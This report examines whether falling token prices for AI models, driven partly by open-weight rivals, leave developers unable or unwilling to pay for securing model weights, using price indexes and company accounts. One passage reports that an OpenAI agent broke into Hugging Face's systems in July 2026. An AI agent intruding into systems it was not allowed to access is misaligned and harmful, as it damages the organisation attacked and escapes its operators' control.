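# Falling AI inference prices and the money for securing model weights

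## What is sold, what is protected, and the argument that prices squeeze security

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, charge by the token for their use. A token is a word or a piece of a word; three English words come to about four tokens. Prices per token have fallen fast, partly because some rivals publish their models for anyone to run. Meanwhile, the models have become worth stealing, both for competitors and for foreign intelligence services. The dispute is over whether cheap tokens leave developers with too little money, or too little reason, to pay for protecting their models.

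A thief would want the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Together they hold nearly everything the model has learned. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The file that stores them can take up terabytes.

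*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief who has a model's weights needs little more than computers to run it on and its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture. The thief also avoids paying to train the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The owner cannot effectively recover a stolen file, because the thief can go on copying it.

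Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone may download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and, if the licence allows, sell tokens from it without having paid for its training. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* records that the Beijing lab Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, under the permissive MIT licence on 16 June 2026. Open-weight models are close enough to the best secret ones to compete with them for many uses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put the lag at less than a year. A company that hosts an open-weight model has no secret weights to guard, and RAND observed that securing particular copies of a public model has no value.

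### One request, from customer to GPU

Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer requests. When a service launches, the operator loads the model's weights into a server's main memory and then into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, where the weights stay. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe GPU memory in a serving system as a stable, read-only store, which may hold the same weights through millions of requests.

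Suppose a customer's software sends in a contract and asks for a summary. The request arrives through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The server splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The GPUs multiply these numbers by the weights in the model's first layer, feed the result into the next layer and continue to the last, which produces a score for every possible next token. The server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A 300-word summary is about 400 tokens, so in the simplest version of this procedure the GPUs run through the weights about 400 times. The customer gets the summary and a bill based on the number of input and output tokens.

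This loop rules out keeping the weights encrypted at all times. They can be encrypted on a disk or a cable, but ordinary multiplication needs the actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that inference demands. Some GPUs offer confidential computing, hardware that shuts out even the machine's operator. On the current NVIDIA chips that Jain and colleagues describe, however, the weights in GPU memory are still plaintext. The hardware controls who may read them but doesn't encrypt them, because decrypting them at every read would slow the chip too much.

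Serving a model also increases the number of places where its weights could be stolen. Developers tend to train a model on a few clusters that they manage closely. Serving it takes far more machines in more locations, many of them rented from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The developer controls the software on a rented server, while the cloud company owns the server, the building and the wiring. Each machine, or each group of machines that shares one large model, holds a complete, usable copy of the weights, so a developer that sells more tokens usually has more copies to protect.

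### Protection from whom, and for whom

RAND grades the protection of weights by the attackers it would probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
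- **SL5:** most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat at SL5, the top of the scale, as an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Costs rise steeply towards that level. RAND's benchmark requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology can now achieve it for inference, in special facilities with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such facilities are quite different from an ordinary commercial service. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed informally that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

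All of this concerns weight confidentiality, which means keeping the developer's weights from being copied. For example, a developer that rents servers abroad may want to be sure that the cloud company's technicians cannot steal the model. Customers instead want data confidentiality, which means that nobody else, perhaps not even the developer, sees their prompts or the model's answers.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but those models' safety filters blocked the raw attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights were free to download, on their own hardware. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also kept the data confidential, because neither the attacker's data nor the credentials it mentioned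 left the company's environment.

Customers commonly use a secret model through the developer's API, which keeps the weights out of their hands but requires them to hand over their data. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which sells hardware meant to protect both the weights and the data, calls most inference today a compromise between these competing interests. One system can keep both confidential, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat them as independent goals that need separate designs. A hospital that pays extra to have its records processed privately may therefore not make the weights any safer.

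### The argument in five premises

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, give a general form of the worry. Developers are racing one another, security slows them down and costs money, and a developer that expects its peers to skimp has a reason to skimp as well. The argument from token prices adds a particular mechanism to this:

1. Token prices are falling.
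2. Margins fall with them.
3. Security adds a material cost to serving.
4. The developer does not bear most of the harm from theft.
5. Customers and regulators do not reward weight confidentiality enough to make up the difference.

According to this argument, developers will spend less on protecting weights than the harm from theft would justify, unless they all have the same duty to protect them.

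Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims that price lists, company accounts and speed tests on real machines could in principle settle. They are also separate claims, because a falling price reduces a developer's margin only if its costs fall by a smaller proportion. If, to use invented numbers, a developer sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $4 on computing, its serving margin (the share of revenue left after computing costs) is 60%. Adding 50 cents for security lowers the margin to 55%. If the price halves to $5 and computing still costs $4, the margin is 20% without security and 10% with it, so the same 50 cents takes half of what is left. If computing costs halve too, the margin without security stays at 60%. With security, it is 50% if security still costs 50 cents, and 55% if that cost has also halved.

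Premises 4 and 5 rest on incentives. Statutes and some public contracts provide evidence about them, but they also depend on the likely damage from thefts that have not happened and on how firms would respond to it. The case for premise 4 starts from what a thief can do with a stolen model. Thiergart considers the lost intellectual property a smaller harm than the thief's ability to strip out the safety training and use the model for anything. Much of the damage from such use would fall on people with no stake in the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about AI risks in general, of which developers "only internalise some of the potential cost", though it is discussing society's resilience, not the theft of weights.

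Mitch and colleagues also set out the contrary view that developers already have strong commercial and reputational reasons to protect their most valuable property. Several have published security commitments, and many have the money and expertise to keep them.

Some simple algebra shows where the two sides part. Let *C* be the cost of a security measure and *d* the amount by which it lowers the chance of a theft. Let *L* be the developer's own loss from a theft and *H* the harm to everyone else. Finally, let *R* be whatever the measure earns from customers or saves in penalties. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will buy the measure if *C* is less than *dL* + *R*. For everyone taken together it is worth buying if *C* is less than *d*(*L* + *H*). The developer underspends when the cost falls between the two:

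*dL* + *R* < *C* < *d*(*L* + *H*)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The measure is worth $50 million to the developer and $550 million to the developer and everyone else combined. A developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it unless customers or regulators make up the $50 million difference between the measure's cost and its value to the developer. Premise 4 amounts to *H* being large relative to *L*, and premise 5 to *R* being small.

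Neither the price of a token nor the margin appears in the formula, but both can affect security spending indirectly. Weights that earn thin profits are a smaller loss to their owner, so a falling margin can shrink *L*. A developer short of cash may also pass up a measure that would have paid for itself. So someone could reject premises 1 and 2 and still expect developers to underspend. Falling prices would be a reason to expect the shortfall to grow.

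The last clause of the conclusion, about binding everyone alike, needs a further assumption about competition. A developer that raises its price alone to pay for security may lose customers to a rival that has not. If all its rivals face the same cost, they can all raise their prices, and customers will pay some share of the cost, which economists call the pass-through. Open-weight models complicate this because a rule requiring every company to protect its secret weights would cost the host of GLM-5.2 nothing, and that host competes for some of the same customers.

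## How fast token prices are falling, and the part open-weight models play

The argument's first premise, that token prices are falling, is true of some prices but not others. In 2026 OpenAI raised the input price of its flagship model in two steps, from $2.50 to $10 per million tokens. That summer it cut the input price of its cheapest current model from $1 to $0.10 per million.

### Three prices for a token

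A list price is the published price of a named model. Developers usually quote it per million tokens, with one rate for input and a higher one for output. A third rate, typically a tenth of the input rate or less, applies to cached input, which is text the server has already processed. For example, an AI agent that spends an hour on a program sends the whole conversation back to the server at every step, and the server can save and reuse its calculations on the earlier part.

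The effective price is everything customers pay divided by the number of tokens they use. It changes when a developer changes its list prices or when customers switch models, negotiate discounts or use the cache more. The constant-quality price is the lowest price any seller charges for a fixed level of performance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in January a developer charges $4 per million tokens for its best model and $1 for a small one, and that customers send half their tokens to each. The effective price is $2.50. By December the developer has a better flagship at $6, and a new small model at 50 cents that performs as well as January's best. The flagship's list price has risen by half, while the constant-quality price of January's best performance has fallen from $4 to 50 cents. The effective price may have risen or fallen, depending on how customers split their tokens. It is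 $3.80 if they send 60% to the new flagship and the rest to the new small model, and $1.60 if they send only 20% to the flagship.

The effective price of tokens can be far below the list price. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, but Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, found that businesses paid $1.42 per million tokens that month. Caching could explain the gap. If 90% of the tokens were cached input at 50 cents per million, 8% were new input and 2% were output, a million tokens would cost $1.45.

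All three measures are prices per token, but the amount of text in a token can vary between models. Everpure, a technology vendor, reported that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same list price as its predecessor, but that the new model split the same prompt into up to 35% more tokens. The same prompt could therefore cost up to 35% more.

### What a fixed level of performance costs

The steepest falls are in the price of a fixed level of performance. The research group Epoch AI measured these falls on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, coding and doctoral-level science. For each benchmark it fixed a score, such as the one GPT-4 achieved, and picked out each model that reached that score at a lower price than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those record-low prices over time. The slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

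On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, the original GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. A year later, Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for 50 cents. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, beat it for 12 cents, about 1/310 of GPT-4's price. The line fitted to the price of reaching this score falls 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

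These steep declines are estimated from few prices. Epoch AI accepted trends with as few as four record prices, and the results it displayed rest on 36 distinct prices in all. It was unsure whether the fastest trends, which began after January 2024, would last. Newer models may also have been trained on the benchmark questions, in which case a cheap model's score exaggerates how well it can replace the older one. The study left out reasoning models, which use far more tokens on the same question because they write out long chains of intermediate steps.

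In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) included those models by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it needed to finish a benchmark. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On a software engineering benchmark it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate uses only 13 prices and is compatible with no fall at all. The rate of decline also depended heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

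Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower partly because Epoch AI included the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own results, in which the median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it dropped models from before 2024. The difference in method probably matters more, since Gundlach and colleagues counted reasoning tokens and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Even so, a fivefold fall cuts the price by four-fifths every year, so the premise holds comfortably for a fixed level of performance.

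Customers don't keep buying the same level of performance, though. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from many sellers. By late 2025, the price of 2023's best performance had dropped about a thousandfold there, while the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant.

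### List prices, and the flagships that went up

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates trends in list prices for three tiers of models, defined by their price per million input tokens: economy (under 50 cents), mid-tier (50 cents to $5) and flagship (over $5). Exponential curves fitted to each tier show prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The flagship curve explains only 3% of the variation in prices, so it is useless as a trend. The economy rate is equivalent to a fall of about 47% a year, compared with 98% for Epoch AI's median. The two figures are compatible because Du tracks whatever sells as an economy model at the time, and each year that is a better model.

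Du's two usable trends are still weak evidence. They come from 62 prices that Du compiled by hand, and the curves explain only 19% of the variation among economy models and 31% among mid-tier ones. Du also sorts models into tiers by price, so a mid-tier model that becomes cheap enough counts as an economy model, and its fall drops out of the mid-tier trend. Du uses GPT-4 both as an example of a flagship and as the start of the typical mid-tier decline, from $30 in March 2023 to $2 for GPT-4.1 two years later.

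Flagship list prices did rise in 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who charted three years of them, found that they had dropped and then turned upward by May (Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, also found budget models rebounding). On 23 April OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4, as Everpure recorded, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also came out at a higher price than earlier Pro models. OpenAI and Anthropic then each introduced a dearer class of model, at $10 for input and $50 for output. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, compiled a timeline of the two companies' announcements, from which these list prices come:

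| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.10 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month discount | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
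| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |

Prices below the top class fell from the end of July onwards, and top-class performance soon became cheaper too. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra in use, and OpenAI released it 26 days after Astra at a fifth of Astra's input and output prices. If that judgement is right, the price of Astra-level performance fell by 80% in less than a month, even though Astra's own list price did not change.

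Anthropic kept Fable 5's input and output prices for Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cached input from $1 to 25 cents. With the mix of tokens used in the GPT-5.5 example, this lowers the bill by a quarter. Woolf estimates that coding agents save 70–75%, assuming that cached input makes up nearly all of their cost.

### What businesses actually pay

Ramp also publishes an index of the effective price that American businesses pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the index fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), published on 22 October, puts it 48% below a late-February peak of $1.22, which works out at about 63 cents. This peak differs from the one Ramp gave in September, presumably because the index was revised or averaged differently.

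Other indexes also show prices falling. One from Silicon Data, which also captures the shift towards lower-priced models, fell by 54% between late May and October, from $2.07 to less than $1. At Vercel, which routes requests to many models, the cost per token in October was 43% of April's level. The dollar figures are less reliable than the direction. Ramp elsewhere put the average for April at 72 cents, which is difficult to reconcile with an index that had peaked well above a dollar only weeks before and was still above 72 cents in August.

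Much of the fall came in a few weeks of late summer. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price dropped 38% to 48 cents and Anthropic's dropped 22% to 90 cents. During the same weeks, customers moved some work to cheaper models, and the share of tokens going to frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol fell from 53% to 45%. That shift explains only a small part of the drop. If a frontier token costs three times as much as any other, the shift lowers the average price by about 8%. List-price cuts and caching must account for most of the rest.

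Ramp's index covers only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. When a business moves a job to an open-weight model, those tokens leave the index, and the move affects the index only by changing the mix of tokens that remain. Open-weight models can therefore have a large effect on the index only by influencing the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic set.

### How open-weight models put a ceiling on prices

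A model with secret weights usually has one seller, or a few licensed by its developer, while anyone with enough GPUs can sell access to an open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies serving models through OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers served open-weight models. Fourteen of the open-weight models had ten or more hosts.

Suppose a host rents a server for $20 an hour and generates 100 million tokens an hour with it, so computing costs 20 cents per million tokens. If the host charges 60 cents, a competitor with the same server can offer the same model for 50, and the first host can then cut its price to 40. This can continue until the price is not much above 20 cents, because the hosts have no training costs to recover or secret weights to guard.

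Real hosts are less interchangeable than this. Some serve the same model several times faster than others and can charge more for the speed. But hosts still compete much harder on price than sellers of closed models do. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts changed the price of an open-weight model in 10.5% of weeks, weighted by usage, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

The price hosts charge for open-weight models limits what the developer of a closed model can charge. Suppose an open-weight model costs 50 cents per million tokens, and a customer thinks the closed model's better answers and support are worth another 30 cents. The closed model's developer can charge that customer at most 80 cents. If cheaper computing brings the open-weight price down to 20 cents, the limit falls to 50 cents. Money the developer spends on guarding its weights does not raise the limit unless the customer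 cares about weight confidentiality for its own sake.

The price ceiling is lowest where open-weight models are good. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models on price and GPQA Diamond scores in November 2025, open-weight models dominated the low and middle price ranges, while the best scores mostly belonged to closed models. Price pressure is therefore greatest on the models whose weights are least worth stealing, because a thief could download something similar for free. A developer has more to protect in a model like Astra, which no open-weight model matched at its launch price and whose nearest substitute was another OpenAI model.

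Through 2025, open-weight models only loosely limited the prices of closed ones, even in the lower ranges of capability. Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark results, yet they never reached 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. Customers were evidently paying for things that benchmarks don't measure. Closed developers also tended to keep a model's price the same for as long as they sold it.

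Some evidence suggests earlier pressure on prices. Du dates a change in how fast prices fell to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered with an open-weight model at 14 cents. Du reads this as the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause. But Du chose the date because it gave the strongest statistical result of all the candidates tried, and the reported significance level does not appear to account for that search.

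### The 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna

OpenAI's price cut to Luna, its small, fast model, on 30 July 2026 is the best evidence that open-weight models can force a closed developer to lower its prices. OpenAI had announced Luna five weeks earlier at $1 for input and $6 for output, and cut those prices to 20 cents and $1.20. It published a chart of model quality against cost per task alongside the announcement of the cut. Woolf notes that Luna would have lost that comparison to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price.

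Cost per task is the fairer comparison, because a model with a higher token price may need fewer tokens to finish. Token prices nonetheless show how far OpenAI moved. DeepSeek had released a smaller model, V4 Flash, in April at 14 cents for input, 28 cents for output and 0.28 cents for cached input. With 90% cached input, 8% new input and 2% output, a million tokens cost:

| Model | Cost of the mix | Relative to V4 Flash |
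|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June | 29 cents | 15 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the July cut | 5.8 cents | 3 times |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | 2.7 cents | 1.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | 1.9 cents | 1 |

The models differ in quality, so the gap in their token prices doesn't measure value for money. OpenAI closed most of that gap within three months. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in September that Luna was now cheaper than some open-weight Chinese models, as Roytburg reported. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described cheap Chinese models as adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

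OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the price cuts as efficiency savings passed on to customers. The company had set GPT-5.6 Sol to work on its serving software, and in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, it says the model found calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, reports that this work lowered serving costs by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient.

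If those two gains are separate and multiply, a token became about 30% cheaper to produce. That would cover the 20% price cut OpenAI made the same day to Terra, its mid-range model, but not the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI also did not change the price of Sol, its strongest model at the time, although efficiency gains of this kind should have lowered Sol's costs too. The deepest cut went to the model with the closest open-weight substitutes, as one would expect if competition was setting the price. Either OpenAI had further savings on Luna that it did not announce, or it accepted a lower margin. Company accounts and GPU rental prices can help test the second explanation.

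### A rival that few businesses use

Ramp concludes from its figures on who buys open-weight models that their adoption is not driving prices down, which looks like a serious objection to all this. In August only 3.6% of the businesses on its platform, or 6.4% of those that paid for any AI, used services like OpenRouter, through which Ramp tracks open-weight and Chinese models. Ramp thinks the true share is probably lower, because these services also sell closed models. But it could also be higher, because the measure misses businesses that run open-weight models on their own machines or buy them through a general cloud company such as Microsoft.

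A small share of customers can still affect a price if they account for a lot of revenue and can leave easily. In June the median business on these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Ramp reported that 5.8% of AI-buying businesses used the platforms that month. If every business had the same number of employees and spent the median for its group, those 5.8% would account for nearly 60% of all AI spending. The assumption is crude, but heavy users clearly make up a much larger share of spending than of customers.

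They are also well placed to switch. Of the businesses on these platforms, 96.4% were also paying OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could compare the models on their own work. Woolf points out that moving a coding job from one model to another can take no more than changing a setting. Because OpenAI publishes one list price, a price cut meant to keep these customers also goes to the many businesses that had never considered DeepSeek.

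If such a price cut works, few customers leave, and the market share of open-weight models stays low. Ramp's 3.6% is therefore equally compatible with a strong threat that OpenAI answered in time and with no threat at all. Token counts add a little evidence. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models account for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classed as open or closed, compared with less than 30% during 2025. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to shop around, so its figures are a poor guide to the average business, but a closed developer would expect to lose these customers first.

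The timing of the price cuts fits anticipated losses better than actual ones. Writing about the June figures, Ramp attributed the lack of broad price cuts to the fact that open-weight models had not visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. The cuts then came even though, by July, the platforms had reached only 6.1% of AI-buying businesses, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have been reacting to a wave of departures. It may have feared one, or it may have been responding to competition from Anthropic.

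### Anthropic, efficiency and customers trading down

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in quick succession. Eleven days after the Luna cut, Anthropic made the introductory price of its mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 5, permanent. Eleven days after that, OpenAI discounted Sol, and on 22 September both companies announced cheaper models. Woolf thinks the two companies are clearly responding to each other, but doubts that this explains a cut as large as 80%. Competition from outside the two companies seems the likelier cause.

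Open-weight models do not seem to limit the two companies' prices equally. Anthropic charged nearly double OpenAI's effective price throughout the year, although its customers could have bought the same open-weight models. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power, but that this advantage is shrinking as OpenAI's lower prices win it a growing share of tokens. For Anthropic, OpenAI looks like a more immediate problem than DeepSeek.

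Over a longer period, efficiency explains more of the fall than competition does. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the two. They reasoned that hosts should already be selling these models close to cost, so prices should fall mainly when serving gets cheaper. Open-weight prices for a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better models and software. One such improvement is the design of DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. Du estimates that this cuts the computing needed per token 18-fold.

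Prices for all models together fell faster than for open-weight models alone, by a factor of about 1.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on mathematics. Under this method, the difference is the effect of competition on closed developers' markups. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that competition had no effect. They could also understate the effect, because hosts of open-weight models may have started with markups of their own and lost them during the period. The data end in November 2025, eight months before the Luna cut, so they don't show what happened in 2026.

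Customers switching to cheaper models also affects what developers can earn from their best ones. In its first month on sale, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp took this as a sign that many businesses would not pay about twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for the extra performance. Some companies have since made cheaper models the default for their staff. Agents also lower the average price per token. OpenRouter's co-founder Chris Clark told Phillips that agents' long sessions consist largely of cached tokens, which sell at a steep discount. Customers can therefore pay less per token without any developer lowering a list price. Cached tokens also cost developers less to serve.

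## Whether lower prices mean lower margins

Whether margins have followed prices down depends on what has happened to costs. The serving margin combines price and cost:

serving margin = 1 − (compute cost per token ÷ price per token)

Take the developer from the earlier example, which charged $10 per million tokens, spent $4 on computing and kept $6. Its price now halves to $5:

| Compute cost per million tokens | Serving margin | Dollars kept per million tokens | Sales needed to keep the same total |
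|---|---|---|---|
| $4, before the price cut | 60% | $6 | – |
| $1, a fall of three-quarters | 80% | $4 | 1.5 times as many tokens |
| $2, a fall of half | 60% | $3 | twice as many |
| $3, a fall of a quarter | 40% | $2 | three times as many |

If a developer's price and cost per token both halve, its margin stays at 60%, but it earns half as many dollars per token and must sell twice as many tokens to pay the same security engineers and guards.

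### Where training and free users go

Companies seldom publish a serving margin. They report a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what they sold, or an operating margin, which also deducts research, salaries and marketing. The three treat an AI developer's main costs differently:

| Cost | Serving margin | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
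| Compute for paying customers | Deducted | Deducted | Deducted |
| Compute for free users | Left out | Varies by company | Deducted |
| Compute for training | Left out | Left out | Deducted |

A company's gross margin depends on whether it counts serving free users as a cost of its service or as advertising. OpenAI's gross margin was 33% in 2025, according to The Information, a technology news site. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion that year on serving paying users and about $4 billion on serving free ones. Its revenue was $13.1 billion, so its margin would have been about 66% if the spending on free users were counted as advertising.

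### What Anthropic's 85% measures

The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, which it filed on 26 October and amended a week later. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion. That expense fell from about two dollars per dollar of revenue to 55 cents.

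That leaves 45% of revenue, but Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, reported 85%. The difference is mostly training costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion for the half-year. Subtracting only this from revenue leaves 85%, so Palazzolo's figure is almost certainly the gross margin for the first half of 2026, and it should be close to the serving margin.

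At least $6.5 billion of the compute bill therefore went to something else. Most of it presumably paid for training and research, and some may have paid for serving free users, if Anthropic counts that as marketing. Kahn describes a further $9.7 billion as computing costs for research, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes researchers' pay.

Kahn also reports that the cost of serving customers had risen 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, which implies a gross margin of 12%. The rise from 12% to 85% shows that a developer's margin can grow while the price of a fixed level of performance collapses, which seems to contradict premise 2. But the 85% margin is weak evidence about what happens when customers actually pay less per token, because the effective price that businesses paid did not peak until around March 2026,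 and much of its fall came in August, after the half-year had ended.

### The quarter in which prices fell

The amended prospectus adds the third quarter, which ran from July to September. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by a research firm, gives the results, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, has the compute bill for the second quarter and the adjusted profit for the first half. The first-quarter figures below for compute and adjusted margin follow by subtraction:

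| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | All compute and infrastructure | Share left after compute | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 28% | about −12% |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 52% | 19% |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 42% | 15% |

The share of revenue left after compute costs is lower than a serving margin because the compute bill includes training (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO*). The adjusted operating margin excludes stock-based pay and some non-cash charitable charges.

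Both measures fell in the third quarter, as expected under premise 2, but cheaper tokens caused little of the fall. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated price reductions and contractual discounts had cost it about $600 million of revenue since the second quarter. Adding that revenue back would leave 44% of revenue after compute costs instead of 42%, so price cuts explain about two of the ten percentage points lost.

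Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute that it had bought on short-term contracts. The company said in its filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), that this compute cost "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, but it did not give the difference. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity on multi-year contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and the share left after compute would have been 52%, the same as in the second quarter.

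The fourth quarter will be a harder test. Anthropic launched the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so third-quarter results reflect little more than a week of its effect. The $600 million also leaves out customers who chose to move to a cheaper model.

Anthropic's adjusted profit still rose in dollars, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can pay for security if it wants to, whatever happens to its margin over the next few quarters.

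### OpenAI's thinner margins

OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, the latest reported figure. The company had forecast 46% for 2025. The Information blamed cloud server costs that grew faster than revenue. Anthropic's margin was −94% in 2024, and the company forecast about 40% for 2025. Comparing OpenAI's 33% with Anthropic's 85% for 2026 would exaggerate the difference between the companies, because the periods differ and OpenAI's figure includes its free users.

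The operating margin was far worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, a loss of $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. The revenue and loss figures come from audited results that became public through press reports.

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to find out whether a single generation of models could pay for itself. They estimated the revenue and costs of everything OpenAI sold in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6.1 billion and serving cost about $4.3 billion, for a gross margin of roughly 30%. This does not independently confirm the 33%, because they calculated the serving cost from that same reported margin.

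Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the other costs included about $1.2 billion for staff who ran the service, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for administration. After these costs, the operating margin before research spending was about −5%, with a plausible range from −30% to 10%. They also left out a payment to Microsoft of about 20% of revenue, which would lower the margin to around −25%.

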